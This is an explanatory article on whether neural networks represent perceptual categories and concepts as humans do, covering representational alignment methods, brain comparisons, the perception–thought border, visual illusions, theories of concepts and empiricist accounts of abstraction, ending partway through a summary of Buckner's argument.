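# Do neural networks represent perceptual categories and abstractions as humans do?

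## What is compared when a network is compared with a person

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. A network trained on labelled photographs can sort new ones into dogs, chairs and aeroplanes, and a network trained on text can continue a sentence or answer a question. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers that often group things in ways people recognise, with cats near other cats and far from cars. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists want to know whether these groupings match human perceptual categories and concepts. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *representational alignment* for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Researchers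 who report that a network represents objects as humans do can mean at least five different things, and good evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### How a picture becomes a vector

A network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and outputs one number, its activation. A single unit has no perceptual abilities, as Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) point out in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*; the network's ability to recognise things comes from many units together.

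Designers arrange the units in layers. In a feedforward network, each layer receives numbers only from below, while a recurrent network also has sideways and backward connections. When a feedforward network processes a photograph, the lowest layer computes its activations from the pixel values, and each later layer computes its own from the activations below it. The final layer gives the answer, often with one unit per possible label. Training sets the weights by repeatedly measuring how far the output is from a target and slightly adjusting every weight to reduce the error. ResNet-50, a popular network for images, has over 23 million weights, and nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle should respond to.

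The activations of one layer for one input form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Take a toy network with a layer of just two units. One of them, "sky in the picture", outputs a number from 0 to 10 that grows with the amount of sky. The other, "animal", outputs 1 if the picture shows an animal and 0 if it does not. Four pictures then give four vectors:

| Picture | "Sky in the picture" | "Animal" |
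|---|---|---|
| Robin | 10 | 1 |
| Penguin | 0 | 1 |
| Bat | 8 | 1 |
| Aeroplane | 10 | 0 |

These numbers are made up. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled units, and a single unit often responds strongly to several things that people would see as unrelated, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Most comparisons with people therefore use whole vectors. Researchers also have to choose a layer, because one picture produces a different vector at each one.

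The designs differ too. In a *convolutional network*, each unit of an early layer covers a small patch of the image, and units with the same weights cover the other patches, so a detector learned at one location works everywhere. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and keeps a running vector for each. Barez and colleagues explain that in each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions and another part transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the running vector, which at any layer is the input plus everything added by the layers so far. A *language model* now usually has the same design, with words or pieces of words in place of patches, and learns by predicting the next piece. A *vision-language model* learns from images together with text. CLIP, a well-known example, is trained to move an image's vector towards the vector of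 its own caption and away from those of other captions.

### What people can supply

Researchers can record every activation in a network that runs on their own computer, but for a person they have only partial substitutes. The easiest is to ask the person. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million such choices from 12,340 people, for 1,854 kinds of object. Even the same person, shown the same three pictures again 16 to 20 trials later, repeats the choice only about 86 per cent of the time. People also differ from one another, so no model could predict more than about 68 per cent of the choices, a limit called the *noise ceiling* (guessing gives 33 per cent). The model that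 Hebart and colleagues fitted to their data predicts 64 per cent, which is close to that ceiling.

Networks and people can also be compared by their mistakes, since two observers can both name 80 per cent of a set of pictures correctly and miss entirely different ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measured how far people and networks get the same pictures wrong, and whether they give the same wrong labels. On undistorted photographs, the networks typically beat people, and mistakes are too rare to compare. Under severe distortion, people fall to chance and stop agreeing even with each other, so there is no consistent human pattern for the networks to match. Between these extremes, people's mistakes generally overlapped more with other people's than with the networks'.

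Response times add a measure of how hard each item is, but they include more than the time perception takes. In one widely used dataset, people took a second or two to classify a small photograph by clicking one of ten labels around it. Finding the label and moving the mouse plausibly took about a second of that, according to *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026). A feedforward network has no response time to compare, because it runs through the same layers for every picture, so researchers have to choose a stand-in. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) chose the earliest layer at which the correct answer can be found and after which it no longer changes.

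Researchers also compare networks with brain recordings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue and shows roughly where activity differs between pictures. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and is much better at showing when activity differs. Both are expensive, so the data sets have many pictures but few people. Hebart and colleagues, for example, used fMRI to scan three people viewing 8,740 images and MEG to record four others viewing 22,448.

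The different kinds of human evidence agree only weakly with one another. For eight people and 100 images, *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compared each person's similarity judgements with the similarities among the same person's fMRI responses, and found a correlation of 0.146. Scanner noise probably accounts for some of the gap, since the correlation rose to 0.198 when the fMRI responses were replaced by a model's predictions of them, which smooth out some of the noise. Even so, a network could match people's judgements closely but their brain recordings poorly, or the reverse, so calling a network "human-like" means little without specifying the human measure.

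### Five claims in one phrase

Suppose someone reports that a network represents animals as people do. That could be any of these claims:

| Claim | What would have to be true | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Network and person respond alike to the same items, mistakes included | Comparison of choices, errors and response times |
| Same information | The distinctions present in the person's states are also present in the network's activations | Probe: a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations |
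| Same similarities | Items that lie close together for the person also lie close together in the network | Representational similarity analysis (RSA): a correlation between two tables of pairwise distances |
| Same causal use | The states that carry the information also drive the response, in both | Causal intervention: changing activations and observing the output |
| Same mechanism | Both get from input to response by the same steps | No single test; a series of interventions that traces the steps |

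If a network and a person shared the same mechanism, described in enough detail, they would also match in their answers, the information they represent, the similarities among their representations, and the causal use they make of that information. A match in any one of these four does not guarantee a match in the others.

Two systems can give the same answers while differing in causal use, meaning which features they rely on to produce those answers. If every cow in a set of test photographs stands on grass, a network that relies on the grass and one that relies on the animal will both score perfectly. A photograph of a cow on a beach could distinguish them. Barez and colleagues count this ambiguity among the main weaknesses of any evaluation based only on outputs.

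The similarities between items in a network's hidden layer can change while its answers stay the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The label the network gave to each training image did not change. A simpler method needs no optimisation. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the distances between items in that layer without changing any answer.

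This proves that the dissociation is possible, not that it is common. Before the tampering, the digit network had a similarity pattern that followed the digit classes, and Braun and colleagues show that orderly solutions like this hold up better when the weights are noisy. Still, some of the gap appears in networks that nobody tampered with. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which object-recognition models that performed better often agreed less with human similarity judgements.

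The easiest case to build is a network that contains information it doesn't use. Suppose we add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The unit may track whether the picture shows an animal, and if it does, a probe will detect this, but removing the unit would not change the output. Ordinary training can also leave unused information in a network. In controlled tests with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found properties that a network did not need for its task but that a probe could read out with high accuracy.

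Similarity scores can also miss something that the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on new examples. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent. By RSA, this network was very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature and quite different from one that had learned only the hard feature. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports a compatible result, that artificial data tuned to match brain recordings could score near the maximum on some common measures without encoding the task-relevant information in the way the recordings did.

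The claims are not wholly independent, though. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the final layers of models with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible affine map, which is a reversible combination of stretching, turning, shearing and shifting. The assumptions have to exclude idle units like the one above. Such a map preserves the information a linear probe can extract, but not the distances between representations. Complete agreement in answers would therefore tell us something about the information in the last layer, but not which items it represents as similar. However, the result applies to pairs of models with equivalent behaviour, and no network yet matches a person's behaviour that closely.

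The claim that a network and a person share a mechanism is the hardest to support, and it can be false even when their answers and the causally important variable are the same. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find the smallest group of units that carried the running answer, He and colleagues replaced a group's activations with those from a run on a different string and checked whether the output followed the copied value. Two units were enough in ten of the networks, nineteen networks needed three, and one needed four. How much this difference matters depends on the level of detail in the description. "Keeps a running tally of odd and even" is true of all 30 networks, while a list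 of units and connections would distinguish nearly all of them. Likewise, a claim that a network and a brain share a mechanism is trivially true or trivially false unless it specifies the level of detail.

The 3D-shape study of Bonnen and colleagues shows that similar behaviour is not enough to establish that a network and a person solve a task in the same way. The task was to pick the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the network scored 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference within the noise. The layer at which the network's answer settled also correlated at about 0.80 with human response times, averaged over groups of trials. (With the network's confidence held constant, a correlation of 0.159 remained.) Yet people do this task by moving their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while the network does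 it in a single pass. Bonnen and colleagues warn that the match in timing may come from the shared demands of the task rather than a shared algorithm, since a hard trial may be hard for any system. Similarity analysis does not settle the question either. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems that transform their inputs by very different functions. Their similarity patterns matched closely on a set of birds and bicycles but poorly on a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

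What researchers can test depends on their access to the network and the brain. They can overwrite chosen activations in a network thousands of times, but they can't do that in a healthy person's visual cortex, so evidence about causal use is much weaker for humans. Developers of commercial models often give outsiders no access to the activations, as Barez and colleagues note, so outsiders can only compare those models' answers with people's.

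## Perception, intuition and thought

A person at a bus stop sees a red shape coming down the road and works out whether it will get her to work on time. Seeing the shape is perception, while working out whether she will be on time is thought, or *cognition*, the wider term that psychologists use for reasoning, evaluating and deciding. The boundary between them matters because a network could resemble human perception without resembling human thought. There is only weak evidence that a network's early layers correspond to perception and its late layers to thought.

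### Two ways to draw the border

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that *modules* carry out perception. A module handles one kind of input, quickly and automatically, and the rest of the mind has little access to its workings. Its most important feature is that it is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that it uses only its input and its own built-in assumptions, whatever the person believes or wants. Reasoning is not limited in this way. When someone judges whether the bus will be late, almost anything they know could be relevant, such as roadworks, a strike or the date.

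The philosopher Ned Block draws the border by the kind of representation instead. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, separates a representation's *content*, which is how it represents the world as being, from its *format*, which is how the representation itself is built. A street map and a list of directions can both give the way to the station, in different formats. Perception, on Block's view, has three features by its very nature:

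- It is *iconic*, or roughly picture-like. As the thing represented changes by degrees, so does the representation, like the column of a thermometer.
- It is *nonconceptual*. It does not use concepts, the representations that people reason with.
- It is *nonpropositional*. It lacks the structure of a statement, which a speaker can deny or join to another with "or". A photograph can show an empty chair, but no photograph shows that either Anna or Ben was sitting in it.

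Thought needs none of these three features, though some thought may have them. Block relies mostly on experiments, and Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, lists four signatures that Block uses to recognise perception. One is adaptation. After staring at lines that tilt left, people see upright lines as tilting slightly right. Another is pop-out, which makes a single red dot among green ones obvious at once. The third is rivalry, in which what a person sees alternates between competing images, and the fourth is seeing contours where none exist. The three deeper features are supposed to explain why these signatures tend to occur together.

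"Nonconceptual" is probably the hardest of these features to accept, because perception sorts things into categories, and that seems to require concepts. People see bands in a rainbow, for example, although the wavelength changes smoothly. Block answers with evidence from infants. Experimenters show a baby one colour until the baby loses interest, then show a new colour beside the old one and measure where the baby looks. At four to six months, babies sort colours into five groups: reddish, greenish, bluish, purplish and a band from orangish brown to yellowish green. They can often tell apart two colours from the same group when they see them together, yet after getting bored with one they show little interest in the other.

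These babies do not seem to use the groups to keep track of objects. In experiments by the psychologist Teresa Wilcox, one object passed behind a narrow screen and a different one came out. Babies of four and a half months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out, which suggests that they noticed the change. When a red ball went in and a green ball came out, babies did not look longer until they were eleven and a half months old. Block concludes that between about six and eleven months, babies perceive colour categories without normally having colour concepts.

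He also reports evidence that complicates this. Some babies watched a red cup pour salt and a green cup pound a peg. After two rounds of this at nine and a half months, or three at seven and a half, they did look longer when the ball changed colour. Block replies that the training may have given them a rudimentary concept that they previously lacked. He concedes, too, that adults often miss colour changes in more crowded versions of the display, and adults certainly have colour concepts. The experiments therefore support a modest conclusion better than the full one. A mind can sort colours perceptually without using the sorting in thought, but that doesn't prove that it lacks the concepts, or that adult perception never uses them. Even the modest conclusion matters for networks: a layer that puts reds near reds may have a perceptual category and nothing that deserves the name "concept". (What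 does deserve the name is disputed, and the next section takes it up.)

Other philosophers doubt that format distinguishes perception from thought. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, objects that some cognition has the same format as some perception, and *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) likewise holds that much of cognition depends on iconic representations. For example, someone who pictures a sofa to judge whether it will fit through a door seems to be thinking with something like an image. If so, format separates perception from propositional thought, but not from cognition in general. Beck prefers the criterion of *stimulus-dependence*, which is roughly that perception depends on what is currently acting on the senses and thought does not. By that criterion, a feedforward image classifier never thinks, however many layers it has, because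 its activations depend entirely on the current image.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published the most famous test case in 1889. Two lines have the same length, but the one ending in fins that spread outwards looks longer than the one ending in ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer to someone who has just measured both. Fodor took this as evidence of encapsulation, meaning that the person's knowledge never reaches the module that produces the appearance.

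Many psychologists think that beliefs and desires do affect perception, which is called *cognitive penetration*. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report such effects. One reports that desirable objects look closer, and another that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper. Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these papers provides compelling evidence. Some effects change only what reaches the eye, as closing one's eyes does. Others come from experience without involving knowledge. People tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as an object in front of a background, but the effect disappears when the outline is upside down, even for people who know what it is. In other cases, people may be adjusting their answers. When Frank Durgin and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers an innocent explanation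 for the backpack, the volunteers no longer judged the hill to be steeper.

Unlike Firestone and Scholl, Block thinks that cognition often penetrates perception, though only in limited ways. He thinks there is still a border between the two, because the border doesn't depend on encapsulation. The Müller-Lyer illusion can't settle whether penetration is common, because it shows only that one belief fails to change one appearance, and other beliefs could still change other appearances.

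The illusion has also served as evidence that culture shapes vision. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported that it was weak or absent in some societies, and they suggested that people learn it from the corners of carpentered rooms. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. The illusion also occurs in other animals, in senses other than vision, and in people born blind whose sight doctors later restored. (Comparisons of city dwellers with Namibian villagers have nevertheless found large differences for some other figures.)

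Networks trained on photographs also show the illusion, at least roughly. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, describes a test for it. The experimenter trains a probe to estimate line length from pictures in which the fins are scattered around, then attaches the fins to the line and checks whether the probe's estimates shift the way human judgments do. A positive result suggests that ordinary image processing can be enough to produce the illusion. It is not evidence for Fodor's kind of module, because an image classifier has no beliefs about the lines to interfere with its processing.

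A vision-language model is a better test because it can receive a picture and the truth about it in one prompt. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. When asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. When told that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure were equal and then asked which *looked* longer, it picked the illusory side practically every time it named a side, just as a person would.

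The models also reported an illusion where people would not see one. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90 per cent of the time. They apparently recognised the well-known figure and gave the usual answer. Recognition is a weaker explanation for the Müller-Lyer results, because the models' answers switched sides when the fins did. But the models could have learned which arrangement of fins people describe as longer, and Watanabe concludes that the data cannot distinguish this from a human-like response to the illusion.

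### Three things called "intuition"

Discussions of neural networks often contrast intuition with reasoning, but "intuition" has at least three meanings, and only one is close to perception.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant uses "intuition" to mean a representation that refers immediately to one particular thing, rather than a hunch or gut feeling. A concept refers to things indirectly, through features that many of them could share. Someone who sees a cup has an intuition of it, and applies a concept when they think of it as a cup. Kant held that knowledge needs both, but scholars still argue about whether he thought intuitions could represent anything without concepts. Block asks a similar question about infants.

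Psychologists who hold *dual-process* theories use "intuition" to mean a judgement that comes fast, automatically and without effort. Daniel Kahneman called the processes behind such judgements System 1, and the slow, deliberate ones System 2. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Amir and Firestone note that Kahneman also used the Müller-Lyer illusion to argue for his division. However, people stop believing that the ball costs ten cents once they do the sum, whereas one line in the illusion still looks longer to people who know the two are equal. That the ball costs ten cents is also a proposition made of concepts, so believing it counts as thought by Block's criteria, and thought can evidently be as quick as perception.

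The third meaning comes from developmental psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey hold that infants have a few specialised systems, known as *core knowledge* or core cognition, which give them early expectations about objects, agents and number. Babies expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path and not to pass through other objects. Philip Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. With the block gone, they looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had taken the visible ends for parts of one object. To test expectations about agents, Amanda Woodward (1998) had babies watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the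 original toy, which suggests that they had connected the reach with its goal. Sceptics reply that babies may look longer simply because one display differs more from what they saw before.

Core knowledge is hard to place if there is a single border between perception and thought. Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that its representations resemble perceptual ones in how they arise and probably in format. But she also argues that contents such as "object" and "agent" are much richer than colour or shape, and that infants use them to predict and to act. Block writes in his preface that fitting core cognition into his account was the problem he struggled with most. Beck would put such cases in a separate category between perception and full thought, which he calls cognition without propositions.

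These meanings are distinct in networks as well. An image classifier that answers in a single pass is "intuitive" in the dual-process sense almost by definition, but that doesn't show whether it expects a hidden object to go on existing. The tests of intuitive physics in a later section address that question.

### Layers of vision models and areas of the brain

The idea that depth in a network mirrors stages in the mind comes mainly from vision research. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex in V1, an area at the back of the head where cells respond to simple features such as edges. They then pass through V2, V3 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to whole objects. From 2014 onwards, several groups found that the layers of object-recognition networks line up with this sequence. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*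 (2024) summarises these findings, in which low layers best predict activity in V1, middle layers best predict the areas after it, and deep layers best predict IT. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) matched each small block of brain tissue to a layer and found that blocks further along the route matched deeper layers. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) used similarity analysis and found the same order in this route and in a second visual pathway higher in the brain.

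Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, found the same pattern with newer vision models and fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of scenes. Language models given captions of the scenes did not show this progression. The pattern has held up better than the inference that the brain must therefore compute in the same sequence as the network.

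*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference by training networks directly on brain recordings. One network had a single chain of layers and learned to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. Another had four separate branches, one for each area. The two predicted brain activity about equally well, with the branched network slightly ahead in V4. In the single chain, the lower layers mattered most for predicting V1 and progressively less for the areas towards V4, as in the earlier studies. This order disappeared in the branched network. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that a single chain produces the order because later brain areas respond to larger patches of the image, and only the deeper layers of a chain cover patches that large. The branched network is anatomically wrong,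 since deleting its V1 branch would leave the others untouched, while losing V1 in a brain would silence the later areas. A model can therefore predict an area's activity well and still be wrong about how the signal got there.

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tried something closer to a causal intervention. They translated a person's brain activity into activations for one layer of an object-recognition network, substituted these for the layer's own, and let the remaining layers run. Activity from every visual area, including V1, produced the most accurate answers when it went into a late layer. If V1 did the same job as an early layer, its activity should have worked best there. Noise in the recordings would pass through more layers if it entered early, but the network tended to remove added noise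 along the way, so noise seems unlikely to explain the result. Sexton and Love's explanation is that later visual areas send information about the object back to earlier ones, which a feedforward network cannot do. In recordings from monkeys, raw activity spread first from V4 to IT, while the information that helped the network name the object spread first from IT to V4.

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, rated 29 neural networks by how well their layers followed the order of the brain's visual areas. The networks that were better at recognising objects tended to be less brain-like in this respect.

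Even a perfect match would not be evidence of thought. V1 and IT are both parts of the visual system, so a network whose last layer resembles IT has reached the late stages of vision, but the comparison does not show that it goes any further.

### A language model and a podcast

Speech seems to offer a way past that limit, because understanding a story takes more than hearing it. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) studied nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Goldstein and colleagues gave the same story to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers, and took each word's vector at each layer. They used linear regression to predict each electrode's activity from these vectors, separately for each layer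 and for many moments between two seconds before and two seconds after a word began. They then noted when prediction was best for each layer.

Deeper layers peaked later. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its peak was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region that includes Broca's area, and 0.92 and 0.93 in two parts of the temporal lobe. At the tip of the temporal lobe, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. A peak before the word could reflect the listener's anticipation or traces of earlier words, and the study's results don't show which. A second model, Llama 2, gave the same pattern. When Goldstein and colleagues replaced the middle layers with simple blends of the first and last, the relation between depth and timing was weaker, so the processing in the middle layers contributes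 to it.

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Are Surprised by How Closely the Brain Resembles AI* (2026) presented this as evidence that brains and language models understand speech in similar steps. The timing result is striking, but that interpretation overstates what it shows.

Language-model vectors can predict brain activity for many reasons, some of them trivial. Words that come at a steady rate, or a signal that changes slowly, can make unrelated quantities rise and fall together. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, analysed the podcast recordings and other data using eight small language models, and compared the real vectors with controls such as shuffled word order and random signals that changed just as slowly. Across the podcast recordings and a set made while patients watched films, only 67 of 432 combinations of data,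 model, layer and measure passed the test. This result concerns how well the vectors predict brain activity and doesn't explain the order of the peaks, but it does mean that good prediction alone is weak evidence of shared processing.

A layer's depth is also a poor measure of how abstract its representations are. Goldstein and colleagues found that layer 22 of 48 best matched the inferior frontal gyrus, a high-level brain region that one might expect the last layers to match best if abstraction increased steadily with depth. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found the best match to brain activity between 40 and 70 per cent of the way through each of six language models, even though next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. They argue that the middle layers build the richest description of meaning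 and the later ones use it to predict the next word.

A more modest reading of the timing is that early layers carry the word itself and deeper ones carry more of its context. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) supports this with scalp recordings. The identity of the current word was easiest to find in early-to-middle layers, and the preceding passage in deeper ones. A listener's brain may likewise identify a word first and relate it to the story a moment later. Both steps are part of understanding language rather than hearing. GPT-2 XL received the podcast as text, so it did nothing comparable to turning sound into words. Of the regions Goldstein and colleagues studied, the one nearest the early auditory cortex showed no match between the order of the layers and the timing.

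The method could not have found Block's border in any case. A regression shows that a brain signal and a layer's vectors vary together, which is evidence about the information they share, but it would fit equally well whether the brain held that information in a picture-like format or as a proposition.

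## Concepts and abstraction

A layer of a neural network can group pictures of skunks together, but whether it has a concept of skunks depends on what a concept is. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations of kinds or properties, which people can use to think about things that are absent. Some philosophers think concepts are abilities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example that having the concept *cat* might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. An image classifier can at most tell cats from other things.

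### Five theories and an altered raccoon

In the classical theory, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that everything in the category meets and nothing else does. The standard example is *bachelor*, which combines *unmarried* and *man*. As Margolis and Laurence describe the theory, a person decides whether something is a bird by checking each part of the concept *bird* against the animal. However, philosophers have found very few definitions that survive scrutiny. Definitions also don't explain why some members of a category seem to be better examples than others. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit.

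Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s led to the *prototype* theory, which explains such findings well. In this theory, a concept is a summary of the properties its members tend to have, and anything with enough of those properties belongs. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer (1978) and Robert Nosofsky (1986) proposed instead that people remember individual examples and compare each new item with all of them. In Nosofsky's model, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and the probability of choosing a category is the item's total similarity to that category's examples divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

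The two theories can make different predictions. Suppose someone has seen two beetles of one species, 1 and 9 millimetres long, and two of another, 6 and 8 millimetres long. A new beetle measures 5 millimetres. That is the average length for the first species, so a prototype theorist would expect the person to choose that species. But both remembered beetles of the first species differ from the new one by 4 millimetres, while one beetle of the second species differs by only 1 millimetre. If similarity is e<sup>−distance</sup>, the summed similarity is about 0.04 for the first species and 0.42 for the second, so Nosofsky's model gives the second a probability of 92 per cent.

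Gregory Murphy and Medin (1985) objected that similarity needs explaining. Plums and lawnmowers have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than ten tonnes, yet people don't group them together. Murphy and Medin proposed that people use explanatory theories, such as theories about how animals grow and breed, to decide which properties matter.

Peter Gärdenfors, in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), treats concepts as regions of a space whose axes are qualities such as hue or size. He expects natural concepts to be *convex*, meaning that anything on a straight line between two members is also a member. This is compatible with prototypes, since assigning every point to its nearest prototype produces convex regions. (Amos Tversky's objection to treating similarity as distance comes up in a later section.)

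Frank Keil (1989) told children a story that distinguishes between these theories. In it, doctors shaved a raccoon, dyed its remaining fur black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. Five-year-olds mostly said that it was now a skunk, and nine-year-olds mostly said that it was still a raccoon. When the doctors turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted the change.

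| Theory | Verdict on the altered raccoon | What to look for in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Skunk if the definition lists looks and smell, raccoon if it lists parentage | A separate state for each condition, and an all-or-nothing response when every condition holds |
| Prototype | Skunk, if the prototype consists mostly of visible properties | A central point for each category, with typical members nearest to it |
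| Stored examples | Skunk, if memories of looks and smell dominate the comparison | Answers that follow the nearest training examples, even far from the category's average |
| Explanatory theory | Raccoon, because surgery does not change what an animal is | States for hidden causes that override appearance and affect other predictions, such as what its young will look like |
| Region of a space | Skunk if the axes are all perceptual; otherwise it depends on how much ancestry counts | Convex regions |

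A standard classifier picks the label whose output unit has the highest weighted sum. This rule always divides the last hidden layer into convex regions, however the network was trained, so only convexity in earlier layers would be informative about how the network represents concepts.

Keil's raccoon experiment cannot test an image classifier, because a good enough disguise produces the same picture as a skunk, and a person who saw only the picture would also say "skunk". The test requires a system that can process the story of the disguise. But a language model that answers "raccoon" may have been trained on descriptions of Keil's experiment, so its answers to questions about invented animals and their offspring would be better evidence.

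People may have more than one kind of concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pluralist views on which people use prototypes to sort things quickly and theories to judge more carefully. Edouard Machery (2009) goes further and argues that these structures have so little in common that psychologists should stop talking about concepts. If the pluralists are right, a network could match people's judgements of typicality and still lack whatever leads a nine-year-old to say that a raccoon altered to look like a skunk is still a raccoon.

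### Locke's triangle

People only ever meet particular raccoons, so they need some way to form an idea of raccoons in general. John Locke argued in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that they do this by leaving out the details that differ between individuals. A child starts with ideas of its nurse and its mother. When it notices that many other people resemble them, it forms the idea of a human being by keeping only what they all share. It forms the idea of an animal by leaving out more details.

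Triangles caused trouble for this account because a general idea of a triangle has to cover triangles with three equal sides, with two and with none. Locke wrote that it must be "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalenon, but all and none of these at once" (equicrural means isosceles, and scalenon means scalene). UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* points out that it is unclear why he put it this way, since elsewhere he described abstract ideas as partial ones. A partial idea of a triangle would leave out the proportions, which would make it none of these triangles rather than all of them.

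George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), asked readers to look in their own minds for an idea that fitted Locke's description, and thought they would find only particular triangles. In his view, an idea becomes general when someone uses it to stand for others of the same sort. A geometer can draw a right-angled triangle and prove that its angles add up to 180 degrees, and the result holds for every triangle because the proof doesn't rely on the right angle. But Berkeley granted that people can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. That concession brings him closer to Locke than his mockery suggests, and leaves him with the similar problem of explaining how people know what to disregard.

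David Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), sided with Berkeley and tried to explain how one idea can stand for many. He argued that the word "triangle" brings a particular triangle to mind, along with a habit of calling up others when needed. Someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and says that all triangles have equal angles will at once think of scalene and isosceles triangles that disprove this.

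Hume gave a similar account of how people think about shape apart from colour. He argued that nobody can picture the shape of a white marble globe without a colour, but people can notice that the globe resembles a black globe in shape and a white cube in colour. He could not explain how the mind finds the right examples, and attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

### Buckner's argument from convolutional networks

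The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), argues that convolutional networks show how the mind could get from examples to general ideas and back again without magic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyday categories are hard to recognise largely because of *nuisance variation*, meaning differences in position, size, angle and so on that don't affect what a thing is. A cat seen from the front can look more like a dog seen from the front than like a cat seen from behind.
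2. A category corresponds to a region in a space of perceived similarity, and nuisance variation tangles the regions of different categories together.
3. A system can therefore learn to categorise by transforming the space in steps until each category's members lie close together, with a flat boundary between them and everything else.
4. Convolutional networks learn such transformations from examples, using the same operations for every category.
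5. Networks can also make the return journey, from a point in the transformed space to a particular picture.
6. The visual cortex of mammals uses the same general kind of mechanism.

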